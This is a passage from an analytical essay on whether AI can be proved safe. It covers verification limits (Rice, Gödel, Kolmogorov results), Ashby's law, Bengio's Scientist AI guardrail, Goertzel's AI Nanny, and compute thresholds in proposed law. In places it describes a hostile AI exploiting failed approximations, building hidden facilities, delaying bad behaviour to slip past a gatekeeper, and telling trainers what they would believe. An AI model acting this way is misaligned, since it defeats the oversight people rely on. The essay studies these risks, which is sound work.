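Omohundro also argued that known physics correctly predicts every experiment under everyday conditions. This is of limited help, because nobody can calculate what a human cell will do from the equations for its particles. Engineers instead rely on approximations tested in ordinary use, and their rules for building bridges work partly because the people following them want the bridge to stand. A hostile AI would look for cases where an approximation fails, as the inventors of the rowhammer attack did with memory chips. Omohundro accepted that current engineering practice would not withstand such an adversary, and so wanted more detailed models.

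His position in this exchange was more modest than the one he and Tegmark had taken in 2023, when they hoped to make an AGI prove that it would never lie, escape or invent a bioweapon. He now said he was focused on protecting infrastructure from attacks by AI. This is a much better target for proof, because engineers can design infrastructure to be easy to verify.

The signing scheme relies on a committee to judge which sequences are safe to make. If the committee approves a sequence that turns out to be deadly, the machine will make it and the theorem will still hold. Omohundro also conceded that an AI might build its own hidden facilities, where the proofs would not apply. The designs he thought could guarantee peace and abundance would need every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure.

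### The price of verified software

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained the popular software-testing tool Hypothesis, made related objections in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification and wants it used alongside other methods, but he thinks its supporters claim too much. He considers even small language models far too large to verify. Some tools simplify the task by treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact, but the proof then applies to a different system.

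Hatfield-Dodds thinks the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches reality. He would prefer people to list the threats and examine each one directly. He said the DNA proposal would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since biologists don't even know what all human DNA does. This is a strong objection to proving that a sequence is harmless, but it does not apply to a proof that a machine checks signatures.

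His point about competition is harder to answer. He doubts that explicit, verified software will ever match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, and making proofs easier to produce would not close that gap. If a verified program missed ten tumours in a hundred and a neural network missed two, a hospital would have good reason to use the network. A ban on unproven systems would take the network off the market, but doctors relying on the verified program would miss eight more tumours in every hundred, and anyone who broke the ban would have a better product.

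He is also sceptical of limiting AI to tools that only answer questions. Someone can turn such a tool into an agent by writing a short loop that asks it for the best next action and carries out each answer.

### Why no checker can judge every program

Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that, for any consistent, computer-checkable set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic, some safe programs cannot be proved safe from those axioms. Omohundro mistakenly claimed that Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees a proof whenever a system has a safety property. The completeness theorem covers only statements that are true in every mathematical structure that fits the axioms.

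Rice's theorem, a closely related result from 1953, applies to properties of a program's behavior, such as never deleting a file, and not to properties of its text, such as having fewer than a hundred lines. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property.

To see why, suppose that a checker always answers correctly whether a program is safe. A programmer could then write a program that works as follows:

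1. The program obtains a copy of its own code, which is a standard trick.
2. It runs the checker on that code.
3. If the checker answers "safe", the program does something forbidden. If the checker answers "unsafe", the program stops without doing anything.

Either answer is wrong, so no such checker can exist. The same proof works for any other property if the programmer replaces the two endings in the last step with the behaviour of one program that has the property and another that lacks it.

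In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to containing a superintelligence. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) restates their construction as a plan to solve a puzzle and then open a safe that must stay shut. The plan is harmless exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A checker that could judge every such plan could also tell, for every computation, whether it finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. Alfonseca and colleagues concluded that no algorithm can always tell whether a superintelligence able to run any program will do harm. Their argument does not show that any particular AI would escape, or that nobody could prove it safe.

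In *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2020) draws on several fields to conclude that people can make AI safer but never 100% safe. He criticizes researchers for assuming that the control problem has a solution, when computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before investing in it. He regards boxes, off switches and tripwires as temporary measures at best.

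Yampolskiy chooses to study the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and accepts that people can fully verify a program that plays noughts and crosses. A solution to the worst case would cover the easier ones, but the lack of one does not show that the easier cases are hopeless. He replies that advancing technology will eventually force people to face the hardest case. This assumes that somebody will build such a system, which a refusal to build it is meant to prevent. He also quotes Yudkowsky's objection that calling Friendly AI impossible is a claim about every possible design, so a single counterexample would refute it. Rice's theorem does not rule out such a counterexample.

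### Three theorems from 2026

Three preprints from 2026 try to derive results about AI safety from these general limits, but their theorems are narrower than some of their conclusions.

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues that some safe behaviour is too complex to certify. The Kolmogorov complexity of a record is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, because a short loop prints them, but a million coin tosses almost always have a complexity of about a million bits. Let *P*(*x*) mean that the behaviour in record *x* complies with a policy, and let *K*(*x*) be the complexity of the record. The theorem applies to any formal theory that proves only true statements, can express these ones, and has proofs that a computer can list. For every sufficiently large *n*, the theory cannot prove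 any statement of the form

*P*(*x*) and *K*(*x*) > *n*.

If a formal system could prove, for arbitrarily large *n*, that some specific string *x* has complexity of at least *n* bits, a short program could search the system's proofs for one of these and print its *x*. The program would need a fixed number of bits for the search, plus roughly log₂ *n* bits to store *n*, which is about 20 bits when *n* is a million. For large *n* the total is less than *n*, so the complexity of *x* would be below *n*, contradicting the proof.

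Hasan also assumes that, for infinitely many lengths, at least a fixed fraction of all possible records comply with the policy. The paper concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant behaviour above a given complexity, but this does not follow. The claim about complexity is the unprovable part, and a safety checker does not need to prove it. If the policy requires a car to stay at least 20 metres behind the one in front, the checker only has to compare two numbers, however complicated the rest of the record is.

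Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, claims that only a system that has stopped changing can have its safety certified to last. The main theorem concerns a computable rule that turns every program into a successor. It treats safety as a property of what a program does and makes three assumptions:

- The successor's behaviour depends only on what the original program does, not on how someone wrote its code.
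- A program that never produces any output counts as unsafe, and so does its successor.
- At least one safe program has an unsafe successor.

Under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it and its successor have the same status, both safe or both unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property.

The theorem is valid, but Gumbau Mezquita wrongly infers from it that no algorithm can predict whether a system already known to be safe will stay safe after the change. In the paper's own example, a "safe" system is one that answers every input, and the change makes it answer only the input 0. Every safe system therefore becomes unsafe, so the outcome can be predicted without examining the system. For some other rules no algorithm can make the prediction in every case, but the theorem does not establish this for all the rules it covers.

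Someone can also prove that a system will stay safe even if it never stops changing. The cold-store controller could replace itself each day with one that leaves a third of the deviation, then a quarter, then a fifth, and so on. Any fraction up to nine-tenths keeps the store within its limits, so a short induction proves every version safe. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that the theorem may not apply if developers permit only a small, fixed set of changes.

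Pérez-Acle's paper is the most careful of the three. An AI writes programs, and a gatekeeper must decide from the code alone whether each may run. The main theorem assumes that the programming language can express any computation, that nothing limits time or memory, and that a machine can check the evidence for every verdict in finite time. It then considers three rules separately:

| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
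|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes, by running the program until it does | No |
| Never let published output depend on a secret | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

So under each of these rules, a gatekeeper's lists of permitted and forbidden programs cannot both be complete and correct. The paper gives an example of a program that nobody can currently prove safe or unsafe. The program checks each even number from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Nobody has found one below 4 × 10^18, but the conjecture remains unproven.

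Real computers have limited memory, so in principle a gatekeeper could run a program until it stopped or returned to an earlier state. But the number of possible states doubles with every bit of memory, so this is feasible only for tiny machines. A time limit also makes the problem solvable, but Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper that is always right must do about as much work on some programs as running them for the whole time allowed.

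### Letting the checker refuse

The standard reply to all these theorems is that a gatekeeper does not have to judge every program. It can allow the programs it can prove safe and refuse the rest. The program that does the opposite of the checker's verdict does nothing forbidden unless the checker certifies it, so by refusing it the gatekeeper blocks a harmless program but lets no dangerous one through. Omohundro likewise replied that developers don't need to verify software in general, because they can design their own systems to be verifiable.

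This is already ordinary practice. The eBPF verifier, which guards the core of the Linux operating system, admits only those extension programs that it can prove safe. Pérez-Acle also shows when such a gatekeeper is possible. Let *O* be the programs that it must allow and *P* all the programs that comply with the rule. A gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict needs a set *A*, which a computer can always recognise, such that

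*O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*.

No such set *O* exists for the three rules above if it must include every compliant program, but one can exist if it contains only programs written in some simple, recognisable form.

The gatekeeper also refuses safe and useful programs. Any method it uses to prove that programs never perform a forbidden action will fail to recognize infinitely many safe ones, some of them barely longer than the gatekeeper's own code. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters, adding fewer than 950 characters each time. Nobody would want to run these programs, so they are little evidence of how often the gatekeeper would refuse useful ones.

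His simulations are more informative. Among all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions in a simple language, methods that never gave a wrong verdict certified 98.2% for the rule against forbidden actions. For the rule about secrets, they certified only 42.6% of the programs whose status he could determine. The share of safe machines rejected can also rise with their size. In a separate experiment on tiny machines, a crude test rejected any machine that contained the forbidden action, even if the machine could never reach it. The test allowed 71.9% of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3% of those with five.

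Only 1.6% of 2.2 million random programs were unsafe, and a test of 128 steps caught every unsafe program whose status was determined. These results do not transfer to AI systems, which are vastly larger. Random programs also rarely hide what they do, whereas an AI trying to get past a gatekeeper could delay its bad behaviour indefinitely.

The most important refusals are of useful systems that developers cannot prove safe. At present these include every large neural network that people want to use directly. Suppose developers submit 1,000 systems, of which 900 are safe, but can prove only 90 of them safe. The gatekeeper stops all 100 dangerous systems and 810 safe ones. If one dangerous system could cause a catastrophe, losing the safe ones may be justified. The theorems imply that developers can never prove all the safe systems safe for every possible batch, but they do not establish how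 close developers can get for the systems people actually want.

### Whether a self-modifying system could pass

A self-modifying system can be proved safe if the proof does not depend on how the AI works. The cold-store gatekeeper keeps the temperature safe whatever the AI proposes, so the AI can rewrite itself freely as long as it cannot alter or bypass the gatekeeper. This works only where someone can specify which outputs are safe.

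A developer could require every new version to come with a proof that it is safe and will impose the same requirement on its own successor. If the original version is safe and follows this rule, every later version is safe too, by induction. Nobody has to predict which changes the system will try to make. However, the proof checker will sometimes reject a harmless improvement.

Changing the checker itself is harder. Gödel also proved that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. The old checker could approve a faster program that accepts only proofs the old one would accept. But it could not show that a checker that adds new axioms to its own is reliable, because that would prove its own axioms consistent. People would have to decide whether to trust the new axioms or keep the old ones permanently.

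Under these rules, the checker would refuse almost every update from ordinary training, which adjusts billions of weights at a time and produces networks that nobody can prove safe. This restriction would cripple a company's AI development, but it is much of the appeal for someone trying to prevent runaway self-improvement.

### What the theorems rule out

The theorems rule out a general procedure that correctly sorts every possible system into safe and unsafe, but they leave open the possibility of a provably safe superintelligence. A law that promised every developer a correct verdict would therefore be impossible to carry out, but a law could still put the burden of proof on developers and forbid any system without a proof.

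Regulators can also reduce wrongful refusals by choosing requirements that are easier to confirm. Pérez-Acle recommends asking for something a program visibly does, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts, because regulators can confirm this from a finite record of its behaviour, but they cannot use such a record to prove that it will never do harm.

Dickson's practical limits are more dangerous than the logical ones, because they can lead a cautious gatekeeper to approve unsafe systems, while the logical limits lead it to reject safe ones. A stricter checker does not prevent these mistaken approvals. Someone has to compare the model used in the proof with the world, and keep doing so after the system is running.

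## Deciding how intelligent the safety mechanism must be

Comparing a proof's world model with the real world takes understanding, and a regulator must decide how much of that work to leave to machines. The objection that safety also requires intelligence combines three claims:

- *Understanding:* a safety mechanism must understand the world to know which actions would do harm.
- *Keeping up:* a guard must be about as capable as the AI it guards, so it has to improve whenever that AI does.
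- *Competing:* safe AI must be capable enough to win customers from unsafe AI, or to defend people against it.

A Singularity requires intelligence that keeps growing until humans lose control, so a safety mechanism's need for intelligence does not by itself lead to one. For each claim that the mechanism must be intelligent, the important question is whether a fixed amount, perhaps confined to one subject, would be enough.

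### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby put the claim about keeping up into mathematical form in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). By "variety" he meant the number of different possibilities.

Suppose a delivery can warm a cold store by any whole number of degrees from 1 to 8. The cooler can either do nothing or remove 4 degrees. The best policy is to ignore rises of up to 4 degrees and remove 4 degrees from larger ones. The store then ends up 1, 2, 3 or 4 degrees too warm, so the two responses have reduced eight possible disturbances to four possible outcomes.

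No cleverer policy could leave fewer. With eight disturbances and two responses, at least one response has to deal with four or more disturbances. Under any one setting, different deliveries lead to different temperatures, so those four disturbances produce four outcomes. In general, *D* disturbances and *R* responses leave *O* outcomes, where

*O* ≥ *D*/*R*.

The cooler would need eight settings to return to the same temperature every time. Ashby summarized this as "only variety can destroy variety". If a more capable AI can cause more kinds of trouble, its safety mechanism seems to need more kinds of response.

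But designers can often violate the law's main assumption, that no single response has the same result against different disturbances. If the owner shuts the door, the temperature stays the same whatever was in the lorry. An off switch and a gatekeeper that refuses everything work the same way. However, shutting the door also means that no goods arrive, so the law mainly limits people who want to stay safe while still taking deliveries.

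The law also concerns only the number of outcomes, regardless of which ones are acceptable. If the goods can tolerate a rise of 4 degrees, two settings are enough.

Variety is also different from intelligence. A table with a million entries provides a million responses without understanding anything. But somebody has to write the table, and nobody can write entries for unforeseen plans. A guard facing such plans has to work out its response as it goes, which is the strongest part of the claim that the guard must keep up.

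### What a regulator has to model

In 1970 Ashby and Roger Conant published a theorem under the title *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. The theorem is much weaker than the title, which seems to establish that safety requires understanding.

In Conant and Ashby's setting, a regulator observes the state of a system and chooses a response, and the state and response together determine the outcome. A regulator is best if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, meaning that the outcome has the lowest possible entropy. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of the best regulators always responds to the same state in the same way.

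To see why, suppose that a regulator responds to the same state sometimes with A and sometimes with B. If A and B lead to different outcomes, always using the response whose outcome is already more common overall (or either one, if equally common) would make the outcomes more predictable, so the regulator was not one of the best. If A and B lead to the same outcome, one of them is unnecessary, so the regulator was not the simplest.

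Conant and Ashby call this regulator a "model" only because its responses depend on the system's state in a fixed way. The cooler's model includes only whether the rise exceeds 4 degrees, and nothing about lorries, doors or the weather. A regulator only has to distinguish between states that need different responses.

The theorem also assumes that the regulator can observe the state. A guard that has to infer from a plan whether someone will get hurt needs enough knowledge to do so, and the theorem does not determine how much. A system can also be predictable without being safe, like a store that always spoils the food.

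How much understanding a safety mechanism needs depends on its task. Omohundro's DNA machine only has to recognise a signature, but a safety mechanism for a general-purpose assistant would need broad knowledge of medicine, computer security and how people deceive each other. Its intelligence would not have to keep growing, just as a pharmacist can spot a dangerous prescription without becoming more intelligent every year. The need for understanding therefore does not show that demanding provably safe AI leads to a Singularity.

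### A simple checker for a clever prover

Proof checking is the best answer to the claim about keeping up, because the checker does not have to improve when the prover does.

Suppose a puzzle has 100 on/off switches and 1,000 conditions that the switches must satisfy together. There are about 1.3 × 10^30 combinations, so a computer that tried a billion per second could need 40 trillion years to find a solution. Checking a proposed solution takes only 1,000 steps. A cleverer solver might find a shortcut, but its answer would be no harder to check.

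Safety claims are often harder to check than this. An engineer can show that *some* combination of switches opens the lift doors between floors by presenting it, but showing that *no* combination does so takes an argument that covers all of them, and the shortest one may be enormously long. Developers can avoid this by designing systems for which a short argument covers every case, as induction did for the cold store. Checkers can also handle very long proofs, such as Alpöge's.

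A fixed program with no intelligence can check the proofs of an AI much cleverer than any human, so the safety mechanism doesn't have to keep up with the AI's intelligence when people can state exactly what they want proved. Writing that specification still takes judgment, and some specifications need it more often than others. A rule that no program may read another's memory needs judgment only once, when it is written, but a committee that approves DNA sequences must judge every new one. If AI scientists proposed a thousand sequences a day and the committee could assess ten, it would have to hold up 99% of them or delegate its judgment to an AI. Delegating would again require a safety mechanism that can keep up with the AI scientists. Holding up the sequences would slow research, but anyone who refuses unproven systems has already accepted such delays.

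### Intelligence without goals

Where nobody can write a specification, the guard has to use its own judgment. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning at the University of Montreal, says such a guard should be "at least as smart as the AI agent" it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. He proposes building a very intelligent guard that has no goals.

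In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) called this system Scientist AI. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. As a guardrail, it would estimate how likely an agent's proposed action was to cause harm, and the surrounding software would block the action if the risk was too high. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop the idea. LawZero describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and "affordances", meaning ways to act on the world. It wants to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

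*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives LawZero's most detailed argument that this would be safe. One unusual feature of the proposed training is that developers label most text as something a person said. For example, "This drug is safe" becomes "the manufacturer wrote that this drug is safe". The Predictor, the neural network that estimates probabilities, has to treat the truth of the claim as one possible explanation of why the manufacturer wrote it. It therefore learns to explain what people say, including their lies and threats, rather than to talk like them.

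The second feature is "consequence invariance". Training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after somebody uses its answers, and developers are not allowed to choose between versions on that basis either, so a version that manipulated people would not be rewarded or selected for doing so.

The Predictor can answer a question directly or by averaging over possible explanations, and the two answers should agree. Suppose it gives a 20% chance that an agent is deceptive, a 50% chance of harm if the agent is deceptive and a 1% chance if it is not. The overall chance of harm should be

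0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 10.8%.

If the guardrail blocks anything above 5%, and the Predictor gives 3% for a direct question but more than 5% for the same question worded differently, the wording determines whether the action goes ahead. The proposed training penalises such inconsistencies, which are common in existing language models. *Latent Coherence* (2026) notes that earlier research found these models breaking even simpler rules, such as that the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 100%.

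Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of training a dangerous Predictor is at most *C* × *R*. To define *R*, they group randomly initialised Predictors by their loss, a measure of how far their answers are from the ideal ones. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a trillion and *C* were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a billion.

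Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because a catastrophe would require the Predictor to underestimate harm on many separate questions in a coordinated way. If a catastrophe needed 40 such errors, and each had an independent chance of one half, all 40 would occur about once in a trillion times. But a network's errors need not be independent. A single hidden tendency, such as underestimating the harm from any plan that gives AI more power, could produce all 40. If training happened to favour that tendency, *C* could be enormous. Bengio and colleagues argue that training puts no direct pressure on the network to develop it, which is plausible, but most of the guarantee depends on this assumption.

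An AI may also not report what it knows. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes a truthful answer, which matches the world, from an honest one, which matches what the AI believes. Rewarding true answers does not necessarily make an AI honest. If trainers can check only some answers, an AI that tells them whatever they would believe can score as well as an honest one. Bengio and colleagues try to prevent this by making the system state its explanations in words, but they concede that it may have knowledge it cannot express.

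Their theorem also does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or the agents that people might build around the Predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the argument a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

Scientist AI is also not yet ready to guard the strongest agents. In July 2026 Nvidia donated computing resources so that LawZero (2026) could train and evaluate its core components at scale. Bengio told CBS News (*We're racing towards huge dangers*) that LawZero had switched to shorter-term goals because AI was advancing faster than he had expected. He hopes eventually to train the guard at the same scale as frontier models, so a limit on training compute would restrict it too unless the law exempted it.

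Eric Drexler also separated intelligence from goals in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that people could obtain superintelligent abilities from a collection of AI services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. A translation service could be better than any human translator without having any goal beyond translating the document. Other services could design and test new services, so that the collection could eventually do almost any job.

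Drexler's proposal avoids the single scheming agent of the Scary Idea, but not recursive self-improvement. He expected services to automate AI research, with each generation helping to build the next. If people let that process run too fast to follow, they could lose control of it even if no service pursued goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues' 2025 paper likewise lists helping to build superintelligence more safely as one of the three main uses of Scientist AI. An intelligent guard without goals can remain at a fixed level of intelligence only if people choose not to use it to build something stronger.

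### Leaving the safety research to AI

Some researchers hope that AI itself can solve the safety problem. Developers would build an AI that is an expert at AI research, have it work out how to make powerful AI safe, and only then deploy powerful AI. The computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks people should use AI for safety research, but in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* he gives two reasons not to rely on this plan.

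One problem is that there will be no gap between the steps, because AI improves unevenly and companies deploy it as it improves. By the time an AI is superhuman at safety research, people will already be using powerful agents where mistakes could do great harm.

Barak's other reason is that he does not expect one brilliant idea to solve the problem. Safety needs many layers of protection, and developers have to build much of the infrastructure in advance. Discovering a flaw in a program is little use without a way to send everyone a secure update. Good practice also spreads slowly. In 1996 cryptographers knew that MD5, a method for detecting changes to files, had weaknesses. Practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used it in 2020. Barak wants developers always to spend a fixed and sufficiently large share of their computing on safety, instead of doing the safety work first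 and the useful work later.

In his first objection, Barak assumes that companies will keep deploying whatever they have. A law that halted deployment once an AI became an expert AI researcher would create the gap that he expects not to exist. But safety research is hard to tell apart from research into making AI more capable, as Barak mentions in passing, and the law would not solve that problem. An AI that can invent a better way to train honest models can probably invent a better way to train models in general. If its developers use the results to build its successor, they have started the recursive self-improvement that the law was meant to prevent.

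It is also unclear how well AI can do this work. In a 2026 experiment, researchers gave frontier agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Safety research is at least as open-ended, and a proof checker can test few of its results. An AI can therefore help a good deal with safety without settling whether its successors are safe. People who delegate that decision to it depend on the judgment of the machine they are trying to assess.

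### Competing with unsafe AI

A safe AI protects nobody if everyone uses an unsafe one. *An audacious singularity analogy* (2025), a blog post by the futurist David Wood, compares this problem to climate change. People rarely give up dirty energy when asked to make a sacrifice, but they switch readily once clean energy is cheaper. Wood hopes people will similarly choose safer kinds of AI, including Scientist AI, because they can cure diseases without the risks of unsafe AI. According to TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*, Bengio thinks people can get such benefits without agents.

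Wood admits that his analogy is too simple, because powerful interests will resist the change and the line between safe and dangerous AI is hard to draw. Another difference is that solar electricity does exactly what coal electricity does, whereas an AI that only answers questions leaves its user to do the work. Many customers will pay more for an agent that does it.

Safe AI would also have to compete with rivals that keep improving. If the two started level, and unsafe AI doubled in ability every year while safe AI improved by only 50% a year, unsafe AI would be more than four times as capable after five years. To keep its customers, safe AI would have to improve as fast as its rivals, with all the risks of doing so.

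Whether defence has the same problem depends on the threat. A verified firewall can keep out a much cleverer attacker if the proof's assumptions about the hardware are right. But defending against new diseases or new kinds of fraud means responding to whatever the attacker invents, so the defender's AI would have to improve along with the attacker's.

Of the three claims, therefore, only the one about competing leads directly to a Singularity. If unsafe AI improves without limit, safe AI must either do the same or lose. A guard that has to judge open-ended plans must keep up with the AI it guards, which also leads to a Singularity, but only if people let that AI keep improving. An enforced limit on the most capable systems would remove the pressure to improve in both cases.

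### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Ben Goertzel suggested that an AI could enforce the limit. He had rejected the demand for a provably safe design in 2010, but *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011) proposed building a "mildly superhuman" machine to delay the Singularity while people worked out how to have a good one. The academic version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), presents the Nanny as a way one of Chalmers's defeaters might come about.

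The Nanny would control a huge force of robots and have access to worldwide surveillance. Its goals would include preventing any technology that threatened its work, helping to abolish disease and scarcity, and handing over to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. It would have strong inhibitions against changing its own goals, increasing its intelligence quickly or doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it.

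Goertzel argued that people cannot halt technology, that it will let small groups do more and more damage, and that humans will become less and less able to monitor them. He also did not want to ban new technology permanently. He thought a Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that could launch a good Singularity, because the Nanny would not have to preserve its goals while radically changing itself.

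According to the reference page *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon disagreed, arguing that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI. Goertzel is right that a machine which barely changes itself avoids one of the hardest of these problems. But someone would still have to state its goals correctly, and a mistake could last for 200 years. Goertzel proposed making the Nanny open to suggestions that it had misunderstood its goals, but he conceded that it might misunderstand that instruction too.

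The Nanny is also less mild than it sounds, because Goertzel imagined it as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. Most people would call that superintelligence. When someone asked how the Nanny would recognise a technology smarter than itself, he compared it to an intelligent person supervising a room full of chimpanzees. The comparison works only if the chimpanzees never become more intelligent. A Nanny of fixed intelligence can remain in charge for 200 years only by preventing anything else from becoming more intelligent than it is.

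The design shows that a very intelligent guard need not cause runaway growth. But people would give up control of the world to a machine on the day they switched it on, and losing control was the main reason to fear the Singularity.

### Whether safety work makes the fall worse

If a safety mechanism works, people can run more powerful AI than they would otherwise dare to. In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that this could make safety work harmful. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall and asks for chalk when she is four feet up. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall, so it is kinder to refuse.

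Applied to AI, their argument has four premises:

1. A safety failure will occur. They define one as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
3. Safety measures increase the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. If people expect an action to make things worse, they should not do it.

The argument's conclusion is that people should not provide AI safety. Cappelen and colleagues present the argument as a puzzle and invite readers who dislike the conclusion to decide which premise to reject. They do not extend the argument to ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, which does not obviously make the instruments more dangerous.

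Cappelen and colleagues dispute the reply that safety might improve faster than the danger grows. They argue that every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety requires very fine control, whereas doing damage does not. Even if AI were as good at protecting as at harming, using it to improve safety would not be enough, because the balance would fluctuate and one bad period could be catastrophic. This matters for Bengio's guardrail, which has to match its agent at all times, not just on average.

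Another reply is that people would learn from a failure. Cappelen and colleagues answer that the same argument then applies to the next climb. They are less sure about a case in which catastrophe will happen whatever people do, since preventing smaller disasters before it might still be worthwhile.

Tam Hunt had reached a similar conclusion in Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*. He argued that any solution will be imperfect, so efforts to make AI safer only encourage people to build more powerful systems in the belief that someone will solve the problem in time. Yampolskiy told him the work might still raise the chance of controllable AI from 1% to 2%, but Hunt thought an increase from one in a trillion to two in a trillion was more likely.

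The premise that failure is certain is the weakest, because it assumes that development never stops. Suppose that a failure in the first year would do 100 units of damage, that this figure grows by 10% a year, and that development ends at the first failure. The chance of failure each year is 50% without safety measures and 20% with them. If development continues until a failure happens, the expected damage is 111 units without the measures and 167 with them, so Cappelen and colleagues are right. But if people stop development after five years, the expected damage is 106 units without the measures and 79 with them, because the measures give a 33% chance that no failure ever happens.

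Cappelen and colleagues mention that people might choose not to develop extremely powerful AI, but leave this possibility for further research. It is the most important reply for anyone planning a refusal, because refusing to build stronger systems stops the increase in AI capability, whereas a better safety mechanism only makes the next increase less dangerous. With these invented figures, the safety measures reduce expected damage if development stops within eight years and increase it if development continues for nine or more.

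## Deciding what the law forbids, licenses and allows

A law against building dangerously capable AI has to identify the forbidden projects before the systems exist. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes prohibiting only the few developments that could lead to a runaway, mainly superintelligence, and managing other powerful AI through licences and liability. He wants the prohibitions defined as precisely as possible. But an inspector cannot tell from a plan alone whether a system would be dangerous, so lawmakers have to define the ban by a feature that usually accompanies danger. They could use training compute, the abilities a model shows in tests, Aguirre's combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, or the use of AI to build its successor.

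### Training compute

For an ordinary language model, a good approximation is

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are essentially the network's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. Passing one token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^25 operations.

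The developer chooses both numbers before the run starts, so a regulator can compare the plan with the limit and a court can rule on it before training begins. This is the main attraction of a compute threshold. Large runs are also hard to hide. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of 10^25 operations would occupy 10,000 chips for about a month.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. The House version would freeze development of most systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). Leading developers passed that figure years ago; outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about twice as much. The European Union's AI Act uses the same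 threshold, but only to impose extra duties such as assessing risks. A freeze at that threshold would cover the successors of every leading chatbot, and also a model of that size that could only forecast the weather.

A fixed threshold misses more as algorithms improve. If they become *g* times as efficient each year, a capability that needs *C* operations today needs *C*/*g*^*t* after *t* years. Nobody knows what *g* will be, but three and six are useful examples:

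| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute for the same capability after two years | A model of that size | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^25 | 100 billion parameters, 17 trillion tokens | 290 days |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^24 | 33 billion parameters, 5.6 trillion tokens | 32 days |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^23 | 17 billion parameters, 2.8 trillion tokens | 8 days |

Under the House bill, the head of a new department would adjust the threshold every year. To keep covering the same capability, that official would have to cut it to a third or a sixth each year, and every cut would bring in smaller companies with fewer chips. Aguirre expects a limit to eventually cover individual chips. If efficiency tripled every year, one chip running for a year could match what 10^25 operations achieve today after about six years. If it grew sixfold every year, this would take less than four. Efficiency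 may not keep improving so quickly, but better chips would shorten these times.

Aguirre sets higher limits. He would require developers to report any model above 10^25 operations and would forbid anything above 10^27. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, one that now needs 10^28 operations would fit under his cap in about two years. He also wants to limit how fast a system runs, starting at 10^20 operations a second. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 2 × 10^12 operations to produce a token, so the limit would allow 50 million tokens a second. A company could use that to run an automated research department of a million copies, each writing 50 tokens a second.

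Developers could also get round a threshold without waiting for better algorithms. They could train a small model on a large model's answers, or use less computation for training and more for answering each question. They could also split one run into several and report each separately. Aguirre's cap makes splitting runs harder because it counts all the compute that goes into a model's output. The House bill counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so a developer gains nothing by switching from one to the other.

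Aguirre is open about these weaknesses. He calls compute a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

### Measured capability

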